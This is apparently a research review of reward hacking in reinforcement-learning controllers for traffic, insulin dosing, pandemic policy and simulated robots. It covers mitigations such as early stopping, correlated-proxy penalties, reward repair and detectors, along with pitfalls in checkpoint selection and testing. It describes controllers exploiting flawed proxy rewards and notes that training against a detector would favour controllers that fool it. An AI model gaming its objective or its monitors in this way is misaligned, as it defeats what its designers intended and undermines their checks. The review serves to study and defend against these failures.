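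The larger network's treatment cost more overall, so it must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it avoided. But this calculation counts only the price of the hospital visit, and many patients would presumably pay more than that to avoid a dangerous episode. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, treating health as the true objective and cost as the faulty proxy.

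Four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also earned points on the true score. However, a proxy that is harmless in one test may do harm in another. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer with too small a penalty on jerky movement, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

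In most cases, the harmful proxies were positively correlated with the true reward across 30 episodes, even after training had led to reward hacking. The correlation was weaker than at the start of training but still high, except for the merging car, where it was negative. Proxies with a very high correlation did not lead to hacking in these tests, so the correlation is some evidence that a proxy is safe, but a positive correlation alone does not guarantee it.

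### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In many of these cases, some training on the proxy helps, but further training does harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically.

Skalse and colleagues represent controllers as points and rewards as arrows. The environment limits how often a controller can take each action in each state, so the points fill a solid shape with flat faces. Training on the proxy roughly follows the steepest route to higher proxy reward. Inside the shape, the controller moves straight along the proxy's arrow, and the true reward also rises as long as the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. When the controller reaches a face, it can only slide along it in whichever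 direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may fall in that direction.

An invented two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose controllers differ only in gentleness $x$ and speed $y$, both measured relative to an untrained controller. The proxy is $y$ and the true reward is $x + y$, so the two arrows are 45 degrees apart. The robot's physical limits are $x + 2y \le 4$ and $x \ge -2$.

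| Stage of training | Gentleness | Speed | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the first limit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| End | −2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At first the robot can speed up without becoming rougher. After it reaches the limit, each extra unit of speed reduces gentleness by two units, and the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The example omits an objective, but the same reasoning applies to wrong weights or any other fault that changes the direction of the arrow.

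Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids and random networks of up to 512 states, using randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a proxy written by an engineer would fail.

These experiments partly confirm the effect of capability that Pan and colleagues reported, since they show that stronger optimisation can lower the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide mixed evidence on training time. With rewards they had already partly corrected, much longer training eventually made an insulin controller worse but did no harm in the traffic and pandemic problems. Neither study tested the effect of network size. Pan and colleagues note that a larger network is not always more capable,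 so they also varied other things. The true reward fell when the cars had finer control over acceleration, although the proxy stayed about the same, and it fell slightly when the pandemic controller received more test results.

### A rule for stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, the designer could stop training near the peak. The difficulty is finding the peak without measuring the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires only a limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's. Training stops at the first step where

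$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat r \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \hat r \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow and the distance is between the points for the old and new controllers. A low ratio means that the controller is changing a great deal for little extra proxy reward. Below the threshold, at least one reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy would fall if training continued.

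In the example, the proxy's arrow has length 1. The ratio is 1 until the robot reaches its limit and 0.45 afterwards. If the designer sets $\theta$ to 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71, so training stops when the true reward is 2, the highest value on this path. If the designer is overconfident and sets $\theta$ to 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, so training continues to the end and the true reward falls to 1.

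Stopping early can also lose true reward. Suppose the robot's job required rough movement, so the true reward were $y - x$. This reward is also 45 degrees from the proxy, and continuing would have raised it from 2 to 5. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases, so it stops in both.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Using the rule on a robot would be harder, because it requires an estimate of how often the controller visits each state, which can take a lot of work to obtain and can be noisy. The designer would also need a reason to trust the chosen angle between the proxy and the true reward, perhaps from expert ratings of a sample of behaviour.

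### Staying close to a controller that works

Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They take a reference policy, such as a model of human driving, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a controller optimised for such a proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward:

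$$J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The definition excludes proxies that made no sense from the start, such as the negative of the true reward, and controllers that are merely mediocre. However, whether a controller counts as hacking the reward depends on the reference policy. A controller that slightly outperforms a terrible reference does not count, even if it is far from what the designer wanted.

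Average speed meets the definition's requirement in the traffic problem, although Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for the merging car. The results probably differ because Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on the controllers they were training, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it on human-like driving. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the proxy's main fault does not show up in their behaviour.

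Keeping the new controller close to the reference policy should therefore keep the proxy reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in the true reward over the reference policy, and the fraction on the right is the improvement in the proxy. Here $J$ is an average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how differently the two controllers spend their time:

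$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time that a controller spends taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp. If a new controller spends 10% of its time there and divides the rest as humans do, $\chi^2$ is 0.82. The bound guarantees a better true reward only if the proxy has improved by more than 0.54 standard deviations. If the controller spends half its time stopped on the ramp, $\chi^2$ is 24 and the proxy must improve by about 3 standard deviations. If humans never stop there, the bound guarantees nothing.

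The training method, which follows from the bound, maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Nobody can calculate the $\chi^2$ divergence exactly for a complicated problem, so a second neural network estimates it by learning to distinguish the new controller's states and actions from those of the reference policy.

A simpler and more common penalty compares only the actions the two controllers would choose in the same state, but small differences in action can add up. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day. If it gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, each decision looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar may end up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited reflects that difference. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee like theirs.

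The table shows their results for traffic and for insulin, where the true objective is health. All figures are true rewards in thousands, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with penalty on states | −2.18 | −54.7 |
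| Proxy with penalty on states and actions together | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

With no penalty, the traffic controller's score was 25 times as negative as the reference policy's. Penalizing states and actions together prevented this and, in both problems, achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. For insulin, penalizing actions alone prevented the disaster but brought no improvement over the reference policy. For traffic, penalizing actions alone worked nearly as well as the best method, while penalizing states alone brought almost no improvement. The argument that small differences add up therefore seems to matter much more for insulin than for traffic.

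These results somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve. The right penalty strength depends on $\rho$, which is unknown in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out, a designer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose this way.

### Training for the worst case

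*Robust Optimization* keeps the idea of a correlated proxy but treats the true reward as unknown. It could be any function that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and training maximises the return under the worst of these functions. The worst case turns out to have a formula. If $G$ is the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations, the method maximises

$$\rho\, G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

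Subtracting $G^2$ removes the part of the change in behaviour that raises the proxy, so the penalty applies only to the rest. If the proxy improves by 0.8 standard deviations for the controller that spends 10% of its time on the ramp, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.32 standard deviations, while this formula guarantees at least 0.39.

The experiments compared the two methods on the same problems. The scores are relative to the reference policy, and the worst-case columns give the return under the least favourable reward that fits the assumed correlation.

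| Method | Traffic, true reward | Traffic, worst case | Insulin, true reward (thousands) | Insulin, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | 16.9 | −19,600 | 6.0 | −27.5 |
| The same, with a better estimate of the divergence | 10.3 | −13,500 | 6.3 | −8.8 |
| Worst-case training | 12.7 | −268 | 6.3 | −1.7 |

In traffic, worst-case training lowered the true reward by a quarter but greatly improved the worst case. In the insulin problem, it improved the worst case without lowering the true reward. Even so, a worst case of −268 means that the traffic controller would score far below the reference policy under some reward consistent with the assumptions, though that reward may be very implausible. *Robust Optimization* therefore also includes a version that considers only weighted sums of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.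 This version achieved a true reward of 16.5 in traffic, close to that of Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The designer can also use the weights in its worst-case reward to see which quantities the controller might be exploiting.

The designer still has to choose $\rho$. The paper trains with several values and keeps the one with the best worst-case return, which does not require the true reward. A bad choice can make the worst-case return much lower. A traffic controller trained with a correlation of 0.9 had a worst-case return of about −95,000 when the actual correlation was 0.3, compared with −268 for one trained at 0.3.

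### Repairing the reward

Preference-Based Reward Repair, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, uses human comparisons to correct an existing proxy reward instead of learning a whole reward from them. It keeps the designer's reward $\hat r$ and learns a correction $g$, so that training uses $\hat r + g$. In each round, a person compares episodes from the current controller with episodes from a reference policy. The method then updates $g$ to fit the person's choices, and training starts again.

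Many corrections could fit the same choices, so the method favours small ones. It is designed to leave the rewards for two episodes unchanged if the proxy already ranks them correctly, and to lower only the worse episode's reward if it doesn't. In the merging problem, a person would prefer episodes in which every car merges, so the method would reduce the reward for stranding a car instead of raising the reward for ordinary driving. The reasoning is that most reward hacking happens where the proxy reward is too high.

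In traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld, the method matched or beat learning a reward entirely from preferences, other ways of correcting the proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. After only two corrections, it beat all of them except in traffic, where learning a reward entirely from preferences did equally well. It also worked when the reference policy was random, whereas a penalty for leaving the reference policy is useful only if that policy is reasonably good.

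But all the preferences came from a formula based on the true reward, with some random error, rather than from people. An insulin episode in these tests lasts 20 days (5,760 five-minute steps), and a human judge would have to compare two of these records and decide which was better for the patient. A doctor with good summary charts might manage this, but the experiments do not test it. Each result also averages only three training runs.

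### Rejecting suspicious experience

The controllers in the tests with planted flaws learned to seek the hidden bonus only after coming across it. Opryshko and colleagues try to stop this by checking new experience before the controller learns from it.

Their method first collects experience that contains no hacking and trains a model to predict the reward. For the robot tasks, random movement was enough, because it rarely triggers the planted flaws. Later, when the robot receives a reward that differs from the prediction, the method copies the controller and trains two versions for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates the return of both from the model's current reward predictions. If the version with the new experience scores lower, the method discards that experience and restarts the episode.

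For example, if the arm in Reacher happens to press the hidden button and receives 50 points, a controller that learns from this will tend to hold the arm at the button. The reward model was trained without the bonus, so it predicts only the usual penalty for being far from the target. The controller therefore scores worse under the model, and the method discards the experience. The method would keep a surprising reward for reaching the target more efficiently, because the resulting controller would also score better under the model.

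In ten runs each on Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while controllers from ordinary training exploited the flaws in the reward they were given. The method took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training on Reacher, 3 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah.

A much simpler method did nearly as well on these three tasks. The researchers trained the reward model on the random movement, froze it and used its predictions as the reward, without checking any experience. This method matched training on the true reward in five of their seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. It failed badly in a gridworld where the model had learned the reward imperfectly, and in one of the ten Ant runs the controller exploited errors in the frozen model. The full method may therefore be safer, but the robot experiments provide little evidence that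 its checks are worth the extra time.

The method also works only if the hack is unexpected. If the reward model has learned to reward the wrong thing from the beginning, the hack will pass the checks. The merging car would probably pass, because the proxy rewards average speed from the first episode and a car stopped on the ramp does raise it.

Where the method applies, it has an advantage over staying close to a reference policy, because it does not penalise legitimate improvement. In four gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any strength of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty would rank the ideal policy above both the reference policy and the reward-hacking policy. In one gridworld, no strength did so in any of ten runs. In another, a suitable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they set up the comparison.

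### Detecting odd controllers

The remaining approach is to inspect controllers after training, without changing the training itself. Pan and colleagues set up a test called Polynomaly, in which a detector is given a trusted controller and must decide whether another controller is acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. They used fairly small networks as the trusted controllers because these had performed reasonably without hacking the reward. For the merging car with average speed as the proxy, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units.

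Their detectors run the unknown controller and regularly measure how much the actions it might choose differ from those the trusted controller might choose in the same state. One detector averages these differences over the episode. Another uses their range, which is large if the controllers mostly agree but sometimes differ sharply. The table gives the probability that each detector rates a randomly chosen problematic controller as odder than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

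| Problem and fault | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, average speed in place of commute time | 53% | 71% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 45% | 88% |

(The columns use two slightly different measures of distance between the controllers' choices, Jensen–Shannon for the average and Hellinger for the range.)

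Neither detector works in every environment. The average difference is barely better than guessing for the merging car and worse than guessing for the pandemic, where the range does best. A designer would not know in advance which to use. Each row is based on only 10 to 23 controllers. One of the researchers labelled them after leaving out the ambiguous cases.

The weakness may come partly from comparing actions, since controllers that choose similar actions can end up in very different states, as Laidlaw and colleagues note. A detector that compared the states visited might do better. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective so that controllers learn to avoid whatever it flags. They warn that training would then also favour controllers that fool the detector, making the detector another proxy to exploit.

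## How does the choice among trained controllers depend on what the objective includes?

A training project usually produces many controllers. Engineers save copies of the network (checkpoints) during training, repeat the training from different random starting points (seeds), and try several sets of reward weights. They choose one controller for the robot, usually by comparing scores.

Choosing among trained controllers is a second round of optimisation. Training searches for network parameters that earn a high reward, and selection then searches the trained controllers for one with a high score. If both the reward and the score omit a quantity, neither stage prevents a controller from doing badly on it. For example, Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist would have won a comparison on logged reward, even though it falls.

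### Similar rewards, different behaviour

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes a training run in which the average reward of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid peaked at about iteration 3,000, dipped slightly, and then stayed within a band until iteration 20,000. That stretch contains thousands of controllers with similar rewards. Engineers typically try several on the real robot and keep one that works, according to Khor and Weng, who call this cherry-picking.

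Controllers with similar scores may behave quite differently. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that learned to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the robot reoriented the peg by dropping it above the hole and regrasping it. This worked in simulation but often failed on hardware because it needed precise timing. The researchers trained several seeds, added random errors to each controller's actions in simulation, and kept the controller that still succeeded most often. They found that this success rate correlated well with real performance. This is a sensible test of reliability, but it would not measure how hard the robot presses on the peg unless pressing hard also caused failures.

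Khor and Weng propose a more cautious ranking, based on the worst average score each controller could get if the robot met the simulated situations in somewhat different proportions. This addresses differences between the simulator and the world. But they take the reward as given, so if it omits energy, their ranking does too.

### Three controllers and one weight

Suppose a designer has three finished controllers and scores each by its speed minus $\lambda$ times its energy use. The figures are invented.

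| Controller | Speed | Energy | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.25$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 6 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| B | 2.2 | 4.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 2.0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A scores higher than C when $3 - 6\lambda > 2 - 2\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda$ is below 0.25. Above 0.25, C scores higher. If the designer leaves energy out of the objective, $\lambda$ is zero, so A scores 3 and C scores 2.

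Like the medium controller in the earlier safety example, B is not the best choice at any $\lambda$. It beats C only when $\lambda$ is below 0.09, and beats A only when $\lambda$ is above 0.44. Yet B is on the Pareto front, because it is faster than C and uses less energy than A, so neither of them is better on both speed and energy.

A weighted sum cannot select B because it can select only controllers on the outer edge of the set, the convex hull, and B lies inside it. On a graph of speed against energy, the straight line from A to C passes through an energy of 2.8 at B's speed, whereas B uses 4.2.

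A limit can again select B. If the rule is to use the least energy at a speed of 2.1 or more, C is too slow and B uses less energy than A. Whether B is a good choice depends on why the designer wants 2.1. C is only slightly slower than B and uses less than half the energy, so for most purposes it seems the better robot. But if the robot has to keep up with a conveyor belt that moves at 2.1, C cannot do the job. A weighted sum cannot express this requirement, because it gives each extra unit of speed the same value at every speed.

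Mixing controllers, like the coin toss in the safety example, can also give an average speed of 2.1. Using A in one run out of ten and C in the other nine does this with an average energy use of 2.4, far below B's. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), choosing at random among the controllers on the convex hull can, on average, match or beat any other controller on the front. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) defends weighted sums with a related result. If training may consider every controller that chooses its actions at random, the set of achievable average returns is convex, with no dents where a controller like B could lie.

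The defence works only if the average is what matters. An investor who repeats the same decision many times can reasonably care only about the average, but beside the conveyor belt, the mixture is too slow nine times out of ten. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) makes the same distinction. Controllers like B are worth finding when the result of each run counts, the user's preferences don't follow a weighted sum, and the controller has to be deterministic.

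Training a controller like B directly is difficult. The Lagrangian method turns a limit into a weighted sum with a changing weight, so with these three candidates it would tend to alternate between A and C. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports failures when using PPO with several scores other than weighted sums, partly because PPO's method of restricting updates does not suit them. Applying a limit to finished controllers is much easier because it requires only measuring them, but B must already be among them.

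The list of candidates also depends on which quantities the designer measures. Suppose a controller D has a speed of 1.9 and uses 2.5 units of energy. C beats it on both, so a designer who compares only speed and energy discards it. If D lands much more softly than the others and the designer cares about wear or noise, D is on the front. Adding an objective can bring discarded controllers back, but it removes a controller from the front only if another ties with it on every earlier objective. A designer who screens on speed and energy before measuring impacts would therefore lose D.

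### Fronts for simulated runners

Researchers have made versions of the standard tests that keep the objectives apart. In the Farama Foundation's *MO-Halfcheetah*, the environment returns two numbers at each step, one for running forward and one for the control cost, instead of adding them. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) gives the usual formulas for this family of tests:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = v + r_{\text{alive}}, \qquad r_{\text{energy}} = -\sum_i a_i^2 + r_{\text{alive}} + C,$$

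where $r_{\text{alive}}$ is a survival bonus and $C$ is a constant. A designer can then see how much speed each saving costs before choosing a weight. But "energy" here still means squared actions. A controller could be on this front and waste a lot of battery power, and another that uses little battery power could be missing from it.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, looked for a cheap way to produce such a range of controllers. They first trained a simulated humanoid with the reward $v - 0.1\sum a^2$. From that starting point, they trained a "risky" version with no action penalty and a "cautious" one with a penalty weight of 1. They then averaged the two neural networks, parameter by parameter:

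$$\theta = (1 - x)\,\theta_{\text{risky}} + x\,\theta_{\text{cautious}}.$$

Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of controllers without further training. Averaging two networks could easily have produced a controller that falls over, but the blends scored better on the two rewards than a linear interpolation between the risky and cautious controllers' scores. A humanoid trained directly with a penalty weight of 0.5 did slightly better than the blends.

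The method saves considerable computation. The initial training took 80 minutes and each further round took 20, and training for every possible weight would need a new round for each one. But the method depends on the shared starting point, which keeps the two networks similar. Its guarantee covers only users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the training rewards, and it relies on an assumption that Rame and colleagues tested but did not prove in general. If neither reward includes posture or impacts, changing $x$ gives the user no direct control over them.

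Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, used a different shortcut by training one network that takes a set of objective weights as input and outputs the parameters of a controller for those weights. For the simulated cheetah, this produced a front ranging from fast running to saving as much energy as possible. The controllers that use the least energy on such fronts may stand still, so a controller on the front is not necessarily useful.

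Janwani and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated BRUCE humanoid with six objectives: following the commanded body movement, following the planned joint movements, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes. One controller they highlight swings the robot's arms, and it made the robot walk faster and more efficiently than a controller that kept the arms rigid. A designer who assumed that arm movement wastes energy, and penalised it, would have excluded the arm-swinging controller. They acknowledge that the designer has to write down all the objectives in advance, which is hard for qualities such as naturalness.

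### Fronts on a real robot

In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for the Unitree Go2 robot that takes three weights as extra input, one each for following commands, keeping the body steady and saving effort. Other reward terms, for regular stepping and posture, stayed fixed. They tried 100 sets of weights in simulation. For 67 of them, no other set did at least as well on all three objectives and better on at least one.

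The experiment on the physical robot compared four settings, with five trials each. The table gives averages for trials that all used the same recorded commands.

| Setting | Energy (J/m) | Position error (m) | Largest tilt (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 124.6 | 0.534 | 0.196 |
| Save effort | 102.3 | 0.624 | 0.187 |
| Keep steady | 132.4 | 0.538 | 0.158 |
| Follow commands | 169.6 | 0.405 | 0.281 |

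Each setting performs best on the measure that matches its purpose, so none beats another on every measure in the table. Compared with the balanced setting, the setting that follows commands closely had 24% less position error but used 36% more energy.

The results were less tidy when an operator drove the robot fast with a joystick. The steady setting then had a smaller position error than the command-following one (0.92 metres against 1.19), used less energy (209 joules per metre against 289) and tilted less. On these three measures, there would be no reason to choose the command-following setting. But its speed error was smaller, at 0.75 metres per second against 0.84, so including that measure puts it back on the front. At low speeds, the steady setting had the smallest tilt of the four and a speed error of 2.2 metres per second, against 0.33 for the balanced one. Someone who chose by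 tilt alone would have picked a robot that hardly followed its speed commands. (The operator's commands varied between trials, so these comparisons are rougher than those in the table.)

Researchers often reduce a front to a single score, the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of outcomes that at least one controller matches or beats, bounded by a fixed poor outcome. If that poor outcome is a speed of 0 and an energy use of 7, the front of A, B and C has an area of 11.36. Removing B would reduce it to 11. A front scores higher when its controllers perform well and vary in their outcomes, but the score includes only the measured objectives.

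Mousa and colleagues found a case where choosing by hypervolume would have led to a bad choice. When they removed the fixed terms for stepping and posture, the hypervolume rose from 0.69 to 0.91, but the share of falls also rose, from 6.0% to 13.1%. The objectives did not count falls separately, so hypervolume could rise even as falls became more common. They advise against choosing by any single summary score.

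The rules of the test can also change the shape of a Pareto front. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 to carry two loose boxes on a flat board. The controller takes two weights that add up to 1, the first for movement and the second for keeping the boxes in place. When the second weight was 0.4 or more, the robot showed a normal trade-off between the two objectives. Below 0.4, it did worse at both, even though movement had more weight.

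This happened because the robot often dropped a box, which ended the test and, with it, any further reward for moving. In training, a dropped box brought a penalty but did not end the episode. If the test had continued after a drop, some of the faster controllers that dropped boxes more often might well have returned to the front.

No fixed reward weight suited every situation, so Namura and colleagues added a second network that adjusts the weights as the robot walks. In one run, the reward weight on the boxes was about 0.95 when the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground and 0.9 on the way down a slope. In 80 trials on real slopes and steps, this version delivered the boxes 68 times, compared with 54 for a controller trained on one fixed reward.

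### The cost of picking the best of many

The highest score usually rises as more trained controllers are compared. If the score omits a harm that tends to increase with it, choosing the highest-scoring controller also selects for that harm.

Suppose the scores of 100 candidates follow a bell curve. The best of them is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that the correlation between the score and an omitted harm is $\rho = 0.5$, perhaps because faster gaits tend to hit the ground harder. The winner's expected harm, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

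$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm of winner}] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \approx 0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25.$$

| Candidates | Expected best score | Expected harm, $\rho = 0.5$ | Expected harm, $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

If scores and harm have a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 candidate controllers is more harmful than the average candidate about nine times out of ten, even though it was chosen only for its score.

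This calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, that the choice depends only on the score, and that harm rises linearly with the score, even at the highest scores. These assumptions will often fail. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so 100 of them may be no more varied than a handful of independent runs. The linear relationship is also doubtful, because where Pan and colleagues found sudden changes in behaviour, the best-scoring controllers did far more harm than a trend fitted to the others would have predicted. If harm is negatively correlated with the score, as falls might be with distance covered, choosing the highest score reduces the harm.

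Measuring harm before choosing a controller helps a great deal. In the same example, a designer could discard every candidate with above-average harm and take the best score among the remaining 50 or so. The expected score would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, but the chosen controller would be guaranteed to have below-average harm.

Picking the best of many checkpoints also makes its score misleading, because the winner is often partly lucky. If an engineer tests 20 checkpoints 64 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 30%, the best will score about 41% on average. The extra 11 points are due to chance, so the same checkpoint would average 30% if tested again.

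*WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling objects such as cables, chose checkpoints by their success in the same trials that it reports, and describes the resulting figures as an optimistic estimate. For one type of controller, the three best checkpoints reached the target in 19, 23 and 24 of 64 attempts. The difference of five successes could be due to chance.

The standard remedy is to choose a controller with one set of tests and report results from another. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did this in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) for a humanoid that balances on one leg. They divided 900 synthetic motions into 720 for training, 90 for choosing a checkpoint and 90 for the final result, and their chosen controller balanced cleanly on 89 of the final 90. Separate tests remove the inflation from the reported score, but if high scores really do come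 with a harm that the objective omits, the chosen controller will still have that harm in the new tests, whether or not anyone measures it.

### When the test is a proxy

Zhou and colleagues also tested eight published humanoid controllers on the 90 balancing motions. None held a clean one-legged stance on any of them, but the strongest stayed upright by hopping or putting the other foot down. A test that counted only falls could be accurate and repeatable, but it would have rated these controllers highly without measuring whether they held the stance.

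Bora found a stranger fault in a push test in which many simulated walking robots started together and were all pushed at once after a fixed time. A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. A push four times as hard is very unlikely to be safer.

The explanation is that the robots were walking in step. Whether a push topples a robot depends on where it is in its stride, for example whether the foot on that side is on the ground. Because all the robots had started together, the push reached every one of them at about the same point, $\phi_0$. The test therefore measured

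$$p(\text{fall} \mid \phi_0) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(\text{fall} \mid \phi)\,d\phi,$$

where $P$ is the duration of a stride and $\phi$ the point within it. The integral is the average over the whole stride, which is what matters if pushes come at unpredictable times. Adding more robots makes the answer more precise but no less wrong.

Bora then pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window. The table shows the share of robots that fell at each push speed, averaged over four directions.

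| Push speed (metres per second) | Walking robots that fell | Standing robots that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 44% |
| 2 | 47% | 62% |

Harder pushes now knocked over more robots, as expected, and an apparent difference between left and right disappeared. A window of exactly one or two strides makes pushes equally likely throughout the stride. If a stride lasts 0.8 seconds, a one-second window covers the first 0.2 seconds of the stride twice, so pushes are twice as likely to arrive then as at other points in the stride.

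A test that pushes every controller at the same time could easily lead to the wrong choice. Controllers with different stride lengths would be at different points in their strides when pushed, so one that happened to have both feet well placed could do better without being more stable.

Another of Bora's tests combined its results incorrectly. It reported the hardest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, which looked good even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction. To show that the robot withstands a push from every side, the test has to use the worst direction.

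Random actions during training can also create successes that the finished controller never repeats. One of Bora's measures of how high the robot lifted its foot read 61% to 69% of the target during training. When Bora switched off the random exploration, the robot did not lift its foot at all. The random movements had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre while the foot still carried about 360 newtons of the robot's weight. Bora's corrected measure counts height only when the foot carries less than 1 newton.

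### A gate that never refused

Selection also happens during training. In a curriculum, the robot moves to a harder version of the task once its performance passes a threshold, so the threshold determines which controllers advance.

Bora trained the humanoid to lift a leg, moving it up a level whenever its error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. After training, the robot still kept both feet on the ground, and the hip that should have raised the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians. Yet it had passed every check and moved up seven times, about as fast as the rules allowed, with a logged error of only 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

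The average hid this because only one joint was badly wrong, and only for part of the movement. If one joint out of ten misses by $e$ radians for 30% of the time and the other joints are perfect, the average error is

$$\frac{0.3\,e}{10} = 0.03\,e.$$

A hip error of 1.03 radians adds 0.03 to the average. The hip would have to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, to reach the threshold of 0.25, so its error alone could not have stopped the robot from advancing.

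A rule against falling would not have helped either, since a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall. Bora recommends using the largest error among the joints involved in the movement, together with physical evidence of the skill, such as a foot raised high enough. Counting refusals also helps reveal a faulty gate, because a gate that lets everything through provides no information about whether the robot has the skill.

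A stricter gate can fail in the opposite way. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lifting phase, but at half height the example movement the robot was copying achieved only about 30%, so even a perfect copy would have failed. Playing the example movement through the simulator once before training would reveal this.

Curricula also make logged scores hard to compare between checkpoints. When Bora began a new stage of training, the program reset the curriculum, and the top speed in training fell from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second. Later controllers were therefore trained on an easier task, so a higher logged score would not have shown that they were better. A fair comparison requires running every checkpoint on the same test.

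These results come from a single simulated robot, but the arithmetic of the averaged error and the synchronised push would apply to any test built the same way.

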